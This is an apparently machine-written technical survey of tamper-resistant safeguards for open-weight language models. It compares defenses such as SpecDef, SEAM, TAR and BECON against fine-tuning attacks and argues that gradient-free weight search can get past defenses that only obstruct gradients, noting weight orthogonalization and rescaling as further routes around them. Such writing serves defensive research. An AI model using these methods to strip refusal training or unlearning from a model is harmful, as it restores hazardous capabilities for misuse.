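# Gradient-Free Weight Search Against Defenses That Obstruct Gradients

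## Fine-tuning with and without gradients

Gradient-free weight search methods retrain a neural network by changing its weights, measuring whether its error has gone down, and using the result to choose the next change. Ordinary training instead computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move. The difference matters for AI safety because several research groups have proposed protecting published language models by making the gradient useless. A method that doesn't need the gradient may get around such a defense if the model has no other protection.

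### Open weights and the order of moves

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on private hardware and alter it. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

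A company that serves a closed model over the internet can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it loses these controls once it releases the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch off any filter that ships with the weights, and that there is no reliable way to stop people using the copies they already have. The remaining safeguards are those that training has built into the weights, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests, and further training can remove these too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists undoing safety fine-tuning among the ways malicious users can strip an open model of its protections. Some developers now plan on this basis. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, which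 develops the open-weight Inkling models, says that refusal cannot count as a durable safeguard. The company fine-tuned versions of its own models to comply with harmful requests, to learn what they could do without refusals, and found no new danger beyond that of existing open models.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who acts only once, before release, and an attacker who then chooses the data, objective, optimizer, schedule and length of training. "Weight holder" is a more neutral term than "attacker" for anyone who has the weights and can change them by any procedure. Most weight holders mean no harm, but even well-intentioned fine-tuning sometimes weakens safeguards.

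A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives changes made to the weights after release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) gave an early definition for language models, which requires a measure of safety to stay high after a broad range of strong attacks. The definition assumes an attacker with a limited budget, for instance 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since that person could build an unprotected model from scratch. The model must also stay useful, which rules out overwriting the weights with noise, even though that would resist every attack. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for stress-testing safeguards, applies a similar condition to attacks, counting one as successful only if the model's general abilities largely survive.

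Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only aim to make this more difficult. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) quantify that difficulty in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. For a given model, attack, dataset and threshold, they define resistance as the smallest number of updates after which the expected loss on that dataset falls to the threshold or below.

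### What a gradient step does

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. For a language model, it is usually the average error in predicting the next piece of text. The harmful loss is this error on responses that fulfil harmful requests, so a model with a low harmful loss readily produces such responses. Zloczower and colleagues pair it with a capability loss, measured on ordinary tasks. A malicious weight holder wants to lower the harmful loss without raising the capability loss.

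Computing a loss takes a forward pass, in which each layer of the network transforms the examples in turn and the software compares the final output with the target. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Backpropagation computes all these rates at once. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015) that it starts from the error at the output and carries its sensitivity backward through the layers, using the chain rule. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), computing a function's gradient this way typically takes two to four times as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many inputs it has.

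First-order methods, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, use these slopes to update the weights. The simplest version multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

A model with a single weight x and the loss L(x) = 10x² shows how gradient descent can fail even when the gradient is correct. The loss is lowest at x = 0, and the slope at any point is 20x. Two runs start at x = 1, where the loss is 10 and the slope is 20. With a learning rate of 0.09, the first step moves x by 1.8, to −0.8, and the loss drops to 6.4. The next step takes x to 0.64 and the loss to about 4.1, and x settles toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.11, the first step lands on −1.2, where the loss is 14.4. The second lands on 1.44, where the loss is about 20.7, and the loss keeps growing with each later step.

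Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, separates them. For this function it is 20 everywhere. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) show in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that, on a quadratic with curvature a, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1 and the distance grows. For a curvature of 20, the limit on the learning rate is 0.1.

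A real model's loss has a curvature in every direction its weights can move. The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for all of them. Cohen and colleagues use the example of two directions with curvatures of 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 is safe there, and it removes 9% of the remaining error along the gentle direction at each step, so a tenfold reduction takes 25 steps. If the steep curvature rises to 2,000 while the gentle one stays at 1, the limit falls to 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.0009, the same tenfold reduction along the gentle direction takes about 2,560 steps.

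The limit is exact for quadratics but only a guide for neural networks. Cohen and colleagues found that, in networks trained by plain gradient descent, the largest curvature tended to rise to about 2/η and stay near it while the loss kept falling, though unevenly. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large-scale training often crosses the limit without becoming unstable.

### A slope from two loss values

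The slope of the loss 10x² at x = 1 can also be found without calculus or backpropagation, by evaluating the loss slightly to each side. The loss is 10.201 at x = 1.01 and 9.801 at x = 0.99. Dividing the difference, 0.4, by the distance between the points, 0.02, gives a slope of 20. This method, called a central finite difference, replaces the tangent to the curve with a straight line through two nearby points. A one-sided version, which uses the losses at 1.01 and 1, gives 20.1 instead of the exact 20.

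The perturbation radius, written ε, is the distance from the centre to each probe, here 0.01. Baydin and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing it. A large radius gives the slope across a wide stretch of the curve, which may differ from the slope at the point itself. With a tiny radius, the computer subtracts two almost equal numbers, and rounding error swamps the answer.

A zeroth-order, or gradient-free, optimizer uses only loss values, so it needs only forward passes. A finite difference along one weight gives one slope, so a model with seven billion weights would need about seven billion extra forward passes for a single full gradient. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives this as the reason machine learning seldom uses finite differences, except on functions with few inputs and to check that gradient code is correct. Practical zeroth-order methods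 for language models, such as MeZO, instead shift all the weights at once in a random direction and measure the slope along that direction alone. They get far less information from each step than backpropagation gives.

### Obstructing the computation or changing the loss

Suppose that first-order fine-tuning methods fail, within some budget, to lower a defended model's harmful loss while keeping the model capable. An optimizer that uses only loss values might still succeed with the compute available to the weight holder, depending on what the defense has done to the model. The toy function is enough to distinguish two cases.

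In one case, the defense obstructs the computation of the gradient. If the software for 10x² returns a slope of zero for every x, gradient descent that starts at x = 1 stays there. Avoiding gradients helps here because the loss is unchanged, so two forward passes still give the correct slope of 20. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a similar defense, which keeps the forward output normal but blocks the backward pass for harmful examples. They assume that the provider can keep the blocking component in place, and they do not claim that the defense covers more general optimization procedures.

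In the other case the defense changes the loss function itself. Let the loss equal 10 for every x of 0.5 or more, and 40x² below that. At x = 1 backpropagation correctly returns zero. A finite difference with a radius of 0.01 compares 10 with 10 and also returns zero. The weight holder is on a plateau, a region where the loss barely changes in any direction, so computing the slope a different way doesn't help. A radius of 0.6 does detect the drop, since the losses at 1.6 and 0.4 are 10 and 6.4, which gives a slope of 3. This works because the probe is wide, but in a space of billions of dimensions a wide random probe may not come anywhere near the edge of the plateau.

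Some defenses leave the gradient of the harmful loss intact but train the model so that lowering this loss raises the loss on benign tasks. A zeroth-order method that minimizes the same harmful loss has no obvious way to avoid raising the benign loss too.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rescale weights that makes the loss's largest curvature as high as the defender likes without changing the model's outputs or loss values at release. Backpropagation still returns the correct gradient, although this defense is the one most likely to be mistaken for obstructed computation because the model behaves exactly as before. The rescaling changes how the loss responds when the weights move, so an optimizer that estimates slopes from forward passes moves over the same steepened surface.

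A vanishing gradient is therefore ambiguous, but a simple test can help resolve the ambiguity. The test is to compute the slope along some direction by backpropagation and again by a finite difference with a small radius. If the two results differ by more than rounding and the choice of radius can explain, that suggests the gradient computation is obstructed. Programmers run the same check when they suspect a bug in their gradient code.

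### What a published evaluation proves

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. An attack-relative certificate is a lower bound on the number of updates that one specified attack needs. A robust certificate must hold for every attack in a family, so it can be no higher than the time taken by the fastest one. Adding an attack to the family can lower the bound but never raise it.

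Most published evaluations test a narrow range of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their safeguard against up to 26 adversaries, all of them fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, schedules, optimizers and batch sizes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for a worst-case analysis of the full range of interventions that someone could apply to the weights.

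Small changes to the tested attack have already overturned results. Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of training, running the same attack for three passes through its data on six defenses, four models and three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it began. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, against 0.528 for the undefended model. However, one defense held harmfulness below 0.07 on one model throughout, though it reduced the model's capability somewhat.

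In an experiment on mutual information and tampering, Rosati and colleagues made a model appear more resistant to attack without removing any of its knowledge. They compared two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, one of which was trained on data that its developers had filtered to remove hazardous biology. Under the same attack, the unfiltered version reached 60% accuracy on the attack's training questions after a median of 125 updates, and the filtered version after 150. The researchers then rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged. The rescaled model needed 225 updates, more than the filtered one.

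The choice between first-order and zeroth-order methods is another such departure, and its effect on a published result depends on how the defense works. If the defense breaks the backward pass, a failed backpropagation attack is only weak evidence that an attacker who does not use backpropagation would also fail. The evidence is stronger if the defense changes the loss itself, though it still does not show that a search with a wider radius or a different objective would fail. A failed gradient-free attack needs equal care, since these methods are slow and the run may have been too short. A fair test has to compare the methods by computation rather than by number of updates, because a zeroth-order update can take as few as two forward passes and gives the slope along only one direction.

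## How defenses obstruct gradient descent on the weights

A defense obstructs gradients if it makes the gradients with respect to the weights vanish, explode or become misleading. A developer can interfere with the backward pass, rescale the weights, or train the model so that harmful fine-tuning either damages it or makes little progress. The inventors of these defenses have tested them almost entirely against gradient-based fine-tuning, and some of their results depend heavily on how they set up the attack.

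### Blocking the backward pass

A language model passes text through a stack of similar blocks called Transformer layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, or piece of text, and outputs an updated list, called a hidden state. The Unidirectional Safety Gate, which Huang and colleagues proposed in August 2026, sits after the last Transformer layer. The forward signal passes through the gate on its way to the output, and the gradient must pass back through it to reach the Transformer layers. If the gate stops the gradient for a harmful example, fine-tuning on that example cannot change any of these layers.

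The first component is a cubic layer. It multiplies each hidden state h, written as a row of numbers, by a single number s that depends on h:

output = s·h, where s = hWhᵀ

Before release, the provider runs a set of harmful examples through the model, finds directions in which their hidden states have no component, and builds a fixed matrix W from those directions. For a hidden state h, the product hW is therefore zero on those harmful examples and usually larger on benign ones. All three terms in the derivative of the output have hW as a factor, so the gradient vanishes for the harmful examples.

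The cubic layer rescales every hidden state, which would ruin the model on its own, so a second component, the inverse adapter, undoes the rescaling. If y is the output of the cubic layer, then yWyᵀ = s³, so the adapter takes the cube root to find s and divides y by it. This fails only when s is exactly zero, because the cubic layer then outputs zero and the hidden state cannot be recovered.

The cubic layer and the adapter cannot preserve the output and block the gradient at the same time. Suppose h is a single number and W is 1, so that the cubic layer turns h into h³ and the adapter takes the cube root. At h = 0.1, the slope of the cubic layer is 3h² = 0.03, which shrinks the gradient about 33 times. The slope of the cube root at 0.001 is about 33, which restores it. The two components together return h, so their combined slope is 1. By the chain rule, the gradient is also restored for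 full hidden states wherever the adapter recovers them exactly.

The blocking in the experiments comes instead from a third component, a gate in the backward pass, whose formula Huang and colleagues give in an appendix. The gate computes the ratio r = ‖hW‖/‖h‖, which is small when a hidden state resembles those of the harmful examples. If r is at or below a threshold τ, the gate replaces the true, nonzero gradient with zero. Otherwise it passes the gradient unchanged. Huang and colleagues treat the gate as a practical approximation to the exact construction, which ran out of usable directions after 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset.

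Such a gate protects a model only while it stays in place. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with one 80 GB GPU and about 100 harmful examples, who can choose the data, optimizer and training pipeline for the exposed weights. They exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the gate, arguing that these would take much more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that providers could prevent such attacks with encryption or by merging the gate with neighbouring computations, and they made a preliminary attempt at merging.

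They tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful questions, fine-tuning the last five Transformer layers with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Without the gate, fine-tuning raised the share of successful attacks on one set, JailbreakBench, from 4% to 55% for Qwen and from 1% to 74% for Llama. With the gate, fine-tuning did not change the share in any of the six combinations of model and dataset.

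That result follows almost directly from the setup. The gate's threshold was set high enough to block every harmful example in the provider's reference set, which included all the examples the attacker trained on. The harmful data therefore sent no gradient to the layers in training. This confirms that the gate works as intended, but it gives little evidence about how hard it would be to lower the harmful loss by other means.

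On BeaverTails, the hardest of the three datasets, the gate also blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, which would slow legitimate fine-tuning. Training can shift the hidden states until the fixed threshold no longer separates safe examples from harmful ones. In one test, Huang and colleagues continued training the Qwen model on benign data unlike the data they had used to set the threshold. At a learning rate of 0.00004, the gate still blocked all the harmful examples but also blocked 41% of the safe ones. At 0.0003, it no longer blocked any harmful examples.

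### Inflating the curvature

The rescaling method from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, which Rosati and colleagues call SpecDef, changes the weights so that gradient descent is stable only with tiny steps. It needs no special software.

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The singular value decomposition, written θ = UΣVᵀ, separates the directions (U and V) from the amounts of stretching, or singular values, which lie along the diagonal of Σ. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a large number α, which turns Σ into Σ̃. It then adds a linear layer after each of them that shrinks the same directions by the same factor:

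θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, followed by θ_comp = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

Multiplying the two matrices gives back θ, so the model's outputs stay the same.

Splitting one weight into two can greatly increase the curvature of the loss. For example, in a model with one weight, w = 2, setting α = 1,000 replaces w with a = 2,000 followed by b = 0.001. Both versions double their input. But for an input of 1, adding 0.001 to w moves the output from 2 to 2.001, while adding 0.001 to b moves it from 2 to 4. If the loss is the squared error, the curvature is 2 along w and 2a², or 8 million, along b. The highest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent therefore drops from 1 to 0.00000025. At that rate, most of the other weights in a large network would hardly move.

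The weight holder cannot compensate for tiny steps by training longer. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at all with SGD or Adam at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶, where the updates no longer have any numerical effect. SpecDef is meant to leave no usable learning rate between those too small to work and those that make training diverge.

To extend the argument to deep networks, the authors prove a lower bound on the largest curvature. The Hessian contains blocks that describe how the weights of two layers interact. In a three-layer network, the block for the first and third layers has the form of a product ABC, where B is the weight matrix of the second layer, and A and C depend on the data and on how the network's units respond to it. The bound is

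σ₁(H) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(B) · σₛ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

σ₁ is the largest singular value, and σᵣ and σₛ are the r-th and s-th largest, for whichever r and s give the best bound. The cosines measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches line up with those of the next. The lower bound on the loss's curvature is the amount the middle layer stretches its input, reduced when neighbouring factors are weak or alignment is poor. Multiplying σ₁(B) by 10,000 multiplies this bound by 10,000 if the other factors stay the same. However, the bound may be close to zero if the matrices are badly aligned, which is a reason to rescale several layers and many singular values.

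The main experiment used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers and then tried to restore the knowledge with AdamW. They tested five learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00003, with three random seeds each. A run ended when the model reached 60% accuracy on a biology test or diverged, which they defined as a doubling of its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

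Without SpecDef, the model relearned the material in about 120 steps at the lowest learning rate and in 26 to 33 steps at the others. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run diverged, after 10 to 13 steps on average. Accuracy ended between 19% and 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

SpecDef was less reliable against fine-tuning on the harmful answers in BeaverTails. Some runs did not diverge at α = 10,000, and it took α = 1 million to make them all diverge. A smaller multiplier could even help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model passed the harmfulness threshold in 293 steps, and the model with α = 1,000 passed it in 33 on average, although perplexity doubled in at least one of the three runs. The authors had expected this effect with optimizers such as Adam because rescaling makes gradients larger, which speeds up learning as long as the steps remain stable.

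An attacker might try to handle high curvature by using an optimizer that adjusts to it. Rosati and colleagues tested three such optimizers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature along each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that its directions all have about the same size.

- **Sophia** did worst, diverging in every run at α = 1,000.
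- **AdaHessian** avoided divergence in some runs at α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, but in none at α = 10,000.
- **Muon** learned faster with α = 1,000 than on the undefended model. At the highest learning rate tested, it reached 62% accuracy in 140 steps, compared with 61% in 316. At α = 100,000, all its runs diverged.

Sophia and AdaHessian are approximate second-order methods, so these tests go beyond the usual first-order attacks. But all three optimizers still need gradients from backpropagation, so none of them searches using only loss values.

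SpecDef barely affects ordinary use. Even with α at 1 billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point. But it obstructs all fine-tuning, including the benign fine-tuning that many people choose an open model for. Its authors recommend it mainly against accidental loss of safeguards, because they also show that an informed attacker can undo the rescaling by making the model larger.

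### Coupling harmful and benign learning

A defense can also let the attacker lower the harmful loss but make the resulting model useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes one such defense, SEAM, which couples the harmful and benign losses so that lowering the harmful loss raises the benign one.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on benign ones. SEAM trains the model to minimize the cosine similarity between them:

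cos(g_a, g_b) = g_a·g_b / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A small gradient descent step on the harmful loss, with learning rate η, changes the benign loss by about −η g_a·g_b. If both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.01, the harmful loss falls by 0.01 and the benign loss rises by 0.005.

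The full training objective adds two more terms. One raises the model's loss on harmful data before release, so an attacker has to lower it further and does more damage to the model in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep it stable.

Minimizing the cosine is expensive, because its gradient depends on how g_a and g_b themselves change as the weights move. That information is in the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Wang and colleagues estimate the part they need by computing each gradient twice, at the current weights and a short distance ε away:

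∇cos ≈ (1/ε) · [ (g_a(θ + εδ_a) − g_a(θ)) / ‖g_a‖ + (g_b(θ + εδ_b) − g_b(θ)) / ‖g_b‖ ]

The direction δ_a is the part of the normalized benign gradient that is perpendicular to the harmful one, and δ_b is the part of the normalized harmful gradient that is perpendicular to the benign one. This is a finite difference between gradients rather than losses, with the same trade-off in choosing the radius. The paper proves that the error grows in proportion to ε when ε is small, but an extremely small value caused numerical problems, so ε was set to 0.001.

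Their main test attacked Llama-2-7B by training it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps with AdamW. The harmfulness score comes from a classifier that rates the model's answers, and the benchmark score is the average on four tests of general ability. Both scores range from 0 to 100, and the figures below are averages over 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Benchmarks, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Benchmarks, SEAM |
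|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At low learning rates, the protected model kept refusing and lost some general ability. At the two highest rates, its answers turned into strings of common words and punctuation, so its harmfulness scores were low only because it had broken down. The cosine term seems to cause this collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut the term's weight in the objective from 0.01 to 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 produced a harmfulness score of 67.5 and left the benchmark score at 47.3.

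Benign fine-tuning still worked. After training on grade-school mathematics problems, for instance, the protected model scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the original. This is the main advantage of coupling over SpecDef, which hinders every kind of training.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it brings harmfulness above 10 and keeps the benchmark score above 30. None of the main attacks on Llama-2-7B met that standard, including runs with plain SGD, with more data, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Three results elsewhere in their paper do meet it:

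- On Llama-3.2-3B, one attack reached a harmfulness score of 17.5 with a benchmark score of 40.4.
- On Llama-3.1-8B, another reached 12.6 and 35.5.
- A third reached 11.7 and 49.7 on Llama-2-7B, using categories of harm that the defender had left out of training.

All three harmfulness scores are still far below those of the undefended models under the same attacks, which were 77.4, 78.0 and 27.1.

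The paper also tests whether the defense depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient exactly. It adds random noise to the gradient at every step of an attack with a learning rate of 0.0001. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 10, harmfulness stays between 0 and 1.8, and benchmark scores stay between 24 and 26. The paper concludes that the defense does not rely on precise gradients. But this attack destroys the model even without noise, so the test mainly shows that noise does not prevent the collapse. The noise also averages to zero, so the attack still follows the harmful gradient on average.

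An attacker can try to get around coupling, in which lowering the harmful loss damages the model, by adding the benign loss to the objective and lowering both. Wang and colleagues also tested this, using a learning rate of 0.00005 and giving the benign loss a weight of up to 0.2. Harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4, just under their threshold, and the benchmark score rose from 42.7 to 44.6. The defense held, but both scores were highest at the largest weight tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would hold at a larger one.

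SEAM failed against weight orthogonalization, an attack that involves no fine-tuning. The attack finds a direction associated with refusal in the model's hidden states and edits the weights so that they can no longer write to it. SEAM's opposing gradients do not hinder this edit because it does not follow the gradient of the harmful loss. The attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to the SEAM model and 99% of those to the original. Extra training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%.

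### Training against simulated attacks

SEAM and SpecDef are both based on a theory of how fine-tuning works and are designed to produce a particular shape of gradient or curvature. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until the attacks fail, without specifying a shape in advance.

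Training begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. Each step after that has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the safeguard survived in that copy and updates the original weights to improve the result. The developer repeats this with several sampled attacks and averages the updates. In symbols, TAR minimizes

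λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs set the balance between the terms. L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived. L_retain preserves general ability by training the model on ordinary text and by keeping its hidden states on that text close to the ones it had before.

An exact gradient for the outer loop would have to account for how every step of the simulated attack depends on the starting weights. To save compute, TAR approximates this gradient by treating the attack as if it had added a fixed amount to each weight, so that the gradient at the attacked copy can serve as the gradient for the original. The idea comes from meta-learning, where researchers usually want a starting point from which a model learns new tasks quickly, whereas the developer here wants one from which the attacker's training progresses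 slowly.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Anyone who stopped the evaluation early would have mistaken this for strong resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on hazardous topics, which pushes the model toward assigning equal probability to every possible next token. After 750 training steps, this held back the simulated attacker throughout the inner loop.

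In its developers' tests, TAR resisted fine-tuning far better than 12 earlier safeguards at a similar level of general ability, and it withstood attacks of hundreds of steps. Rosati and colleagues later overcame it by varying the learning rate. Because the simulated attackers in TAR's inner loop all follow gradients, TAR shapes the loss mainly around the paths they take, and its objective does not directly protect other regions of weight space.

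### Condition numbers and plateaus

A cheaper alternative to simulating whole attacks is to shape the harmful loss in the immediate neighbourhood of the released weights. Researchers call this immunization. An early version, by Amber Yijia Zheng and colleagues, tried to raise the condition number κ of the harmful loss, which is its largest curvature divided by its smallest. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, trace the reasoning to a standard result about gradient descent on a loss that curves upward in every direction:

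‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

The left side is the squared distance from the minimum θ* after t steps. If κ is 2,000, the right side shrinks by only 0.05% per step, which suggests very slow learning.

Nguyen and colleagues object that this is only an upper limit on the distance, and that gradient descent may do much better. A simple example supports their objection. The loss 1000u² + 0.5v² has curvatures of 2,000 and 1, so κ is 2,000. But a single step from u = 1, v = 0 with a learning rate of 1/2,000 lands exactly on the minimum, because the starting point differs from the minimum only in the steep direction, where progress is fast.

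To guarantee slow learning, a defender needs a lower limit on the loss that remains. The one that Nguyen and colleagues derive has this form for small learning rates:

remaining gap ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ · initial gap − a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths along the path

The gap is the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. A high condition number keeps the first term large, but large gradients can cancel it. In the example, the gradient at the starting point is 2,000, and a similar bound for larger learning rates falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The defender therefore needs small gradients as well as a high condition number, and must put the released model on a plateau of the harmful loss. The proof assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction and that each step uses the entire dataset. Fine-tuning a language model normally meets neither condition,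 so the theorem gives a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works there.

The resulting method, BECON, trains the model to refuse and adds terms for both goals. For the plateau, the developer moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest and penalizes the drop in loss. When ρ is small, the drop is about ρ times the length of the gradient, so reducing the drop flattens the loss. The term measures flatness only in the direction a gradient step would take and only out to the distance ρ, but the proof needs small gradients along the attacker's entire path.

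Calculating the exact condition number for a language model requires too much computation, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as a rough indicator of curvature. Training raises the largest of these values and lowers the smallest. Raising the largest works against the plateau term to some extent, since it lengthens one group's gradient.

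An experiment that tested the defense's parts separately and together suggests that the plateau accounts for most of the protection. It simulated a fine-tuning service in which 20% of a customer's data was harmful. After fine-tuning, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test requests. Adding only the condition-number terms reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4%, and adding both reduced it to 3.7%.

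For open weights, where the attacker controls the whole process, BECON's protection was temporary. Nguyen and colleagues attacked a BECON-trained Llama-2-7B with AdamW and LoRA, using only harmful examples. The share of harmful answers was 1.0% after 5 passes through the data, 3.4% after 10, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 had a similar effect, increasing the share from 1.0% to 34.3%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

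They also found that Booster, an earlier defense with a similar penalty on the drop in harmful loss, did about as well against these attacks. In a separate test, they trained all of the model's weights on 100 harmful examples, and harmful answers stayed below 6%. They gave no result for an undefended model under that attack, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from BECON. BECON also reduced general ability somewhat, with accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, falling from 76.3% to 71.7%.

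### Which defenses leave the forward function unchanged

Some researchers try to make a model non-fine-tunable even earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The developer uses a secret mask to concentrate what the model learns in a subset of its weights, then publishes all the weights but keeps the mask private. Anyone who fine-tunes the model, for good or bad ends, doesn't know which weights matter most.

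The forward function, which maps input text to output, determines every loss value that a zeroth-order method can measure. Two of the mechanisms do not change this function, apart from rounding error.

| Mechanism | Forward function at release | What the defense changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backward blocking (Unidirectional Safety Gate) | Unchanged | The gradient that the software returns for harmful examples |
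| Curvature inflation (SpecDef) | Unchanged | How strongly outputs and losses respond when the weights move |
| Coupling (SEAM) | Changed by training | The angle between harmful and benign gradients, and the harmful loss itself |
| Simulated attacks (TAR) | Changed by training | The loss along the paths of simulated fine-tuning attacks |
| Plateaus and condition numbers (BECON) | Changed by training | The slope and curvature of the harmful loss near the released weights |
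| Masked pretraining | No earlier version to preserve | Which weights hold most of what the model has learned |

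## How gradient-free attacks exposed masked gradients in image classifiers

Researchers defending image classifiers encountered misleading gradients several years before anyone tried to make open weights tamper-resistant. Many of their early defenses seemed to work because they made gradients less useful to attackers, but the classifiers remained almost as easy to fool as before. Attackers exposed this both by repairing the gradient and by searching without one.

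### Adversarial examples and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. For images, an attacker may usually change each pixel by no more than a fixed bound, such as 8/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for a person to notice. Researchers report a defense's robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

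The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, while the weights stay fixed. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong answer, then pulls back any pixel that has crossed the bound. This requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network itself. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, which is the same kind of information a zeroth-order optimizer uses. Each submission, or query, requires one forward pass.

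Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, coined the term gradient masking for defenses that leave an attacker without useful gradients. They got around such defenses by training a substitute model, using its gradients to make adversarial examples, and trying these on the defended model. Up to 71.25% of the examples fooled a model trained against pixel changes of 0.15, but the attack failed on a model trained against changes of 0.3. They concluded that the weaker defense had made the model resist only very small changes, and that slightly larger ones still caused errors. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) argues more generally that if a defense makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't correct the wrong predictions, examples from another model can evade it.

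Developers can also mask gradients unintentionally. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that when the attack takes only one gradient step, the model can either remove its errors near each image or reshape the loss so that the step doesn't find them, and both do equally well in training. In the paper's experiments, one-step attacks on such models produced images so weak that even undefended models classified them easily. TAR had a similar flaw when its developers trained the model to maximize the simulated attacker's loss.

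### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defenses whose design inevitably masks gradients. They called this effect obfuscated gradients and found three forms of it, with a different way to overcome each.

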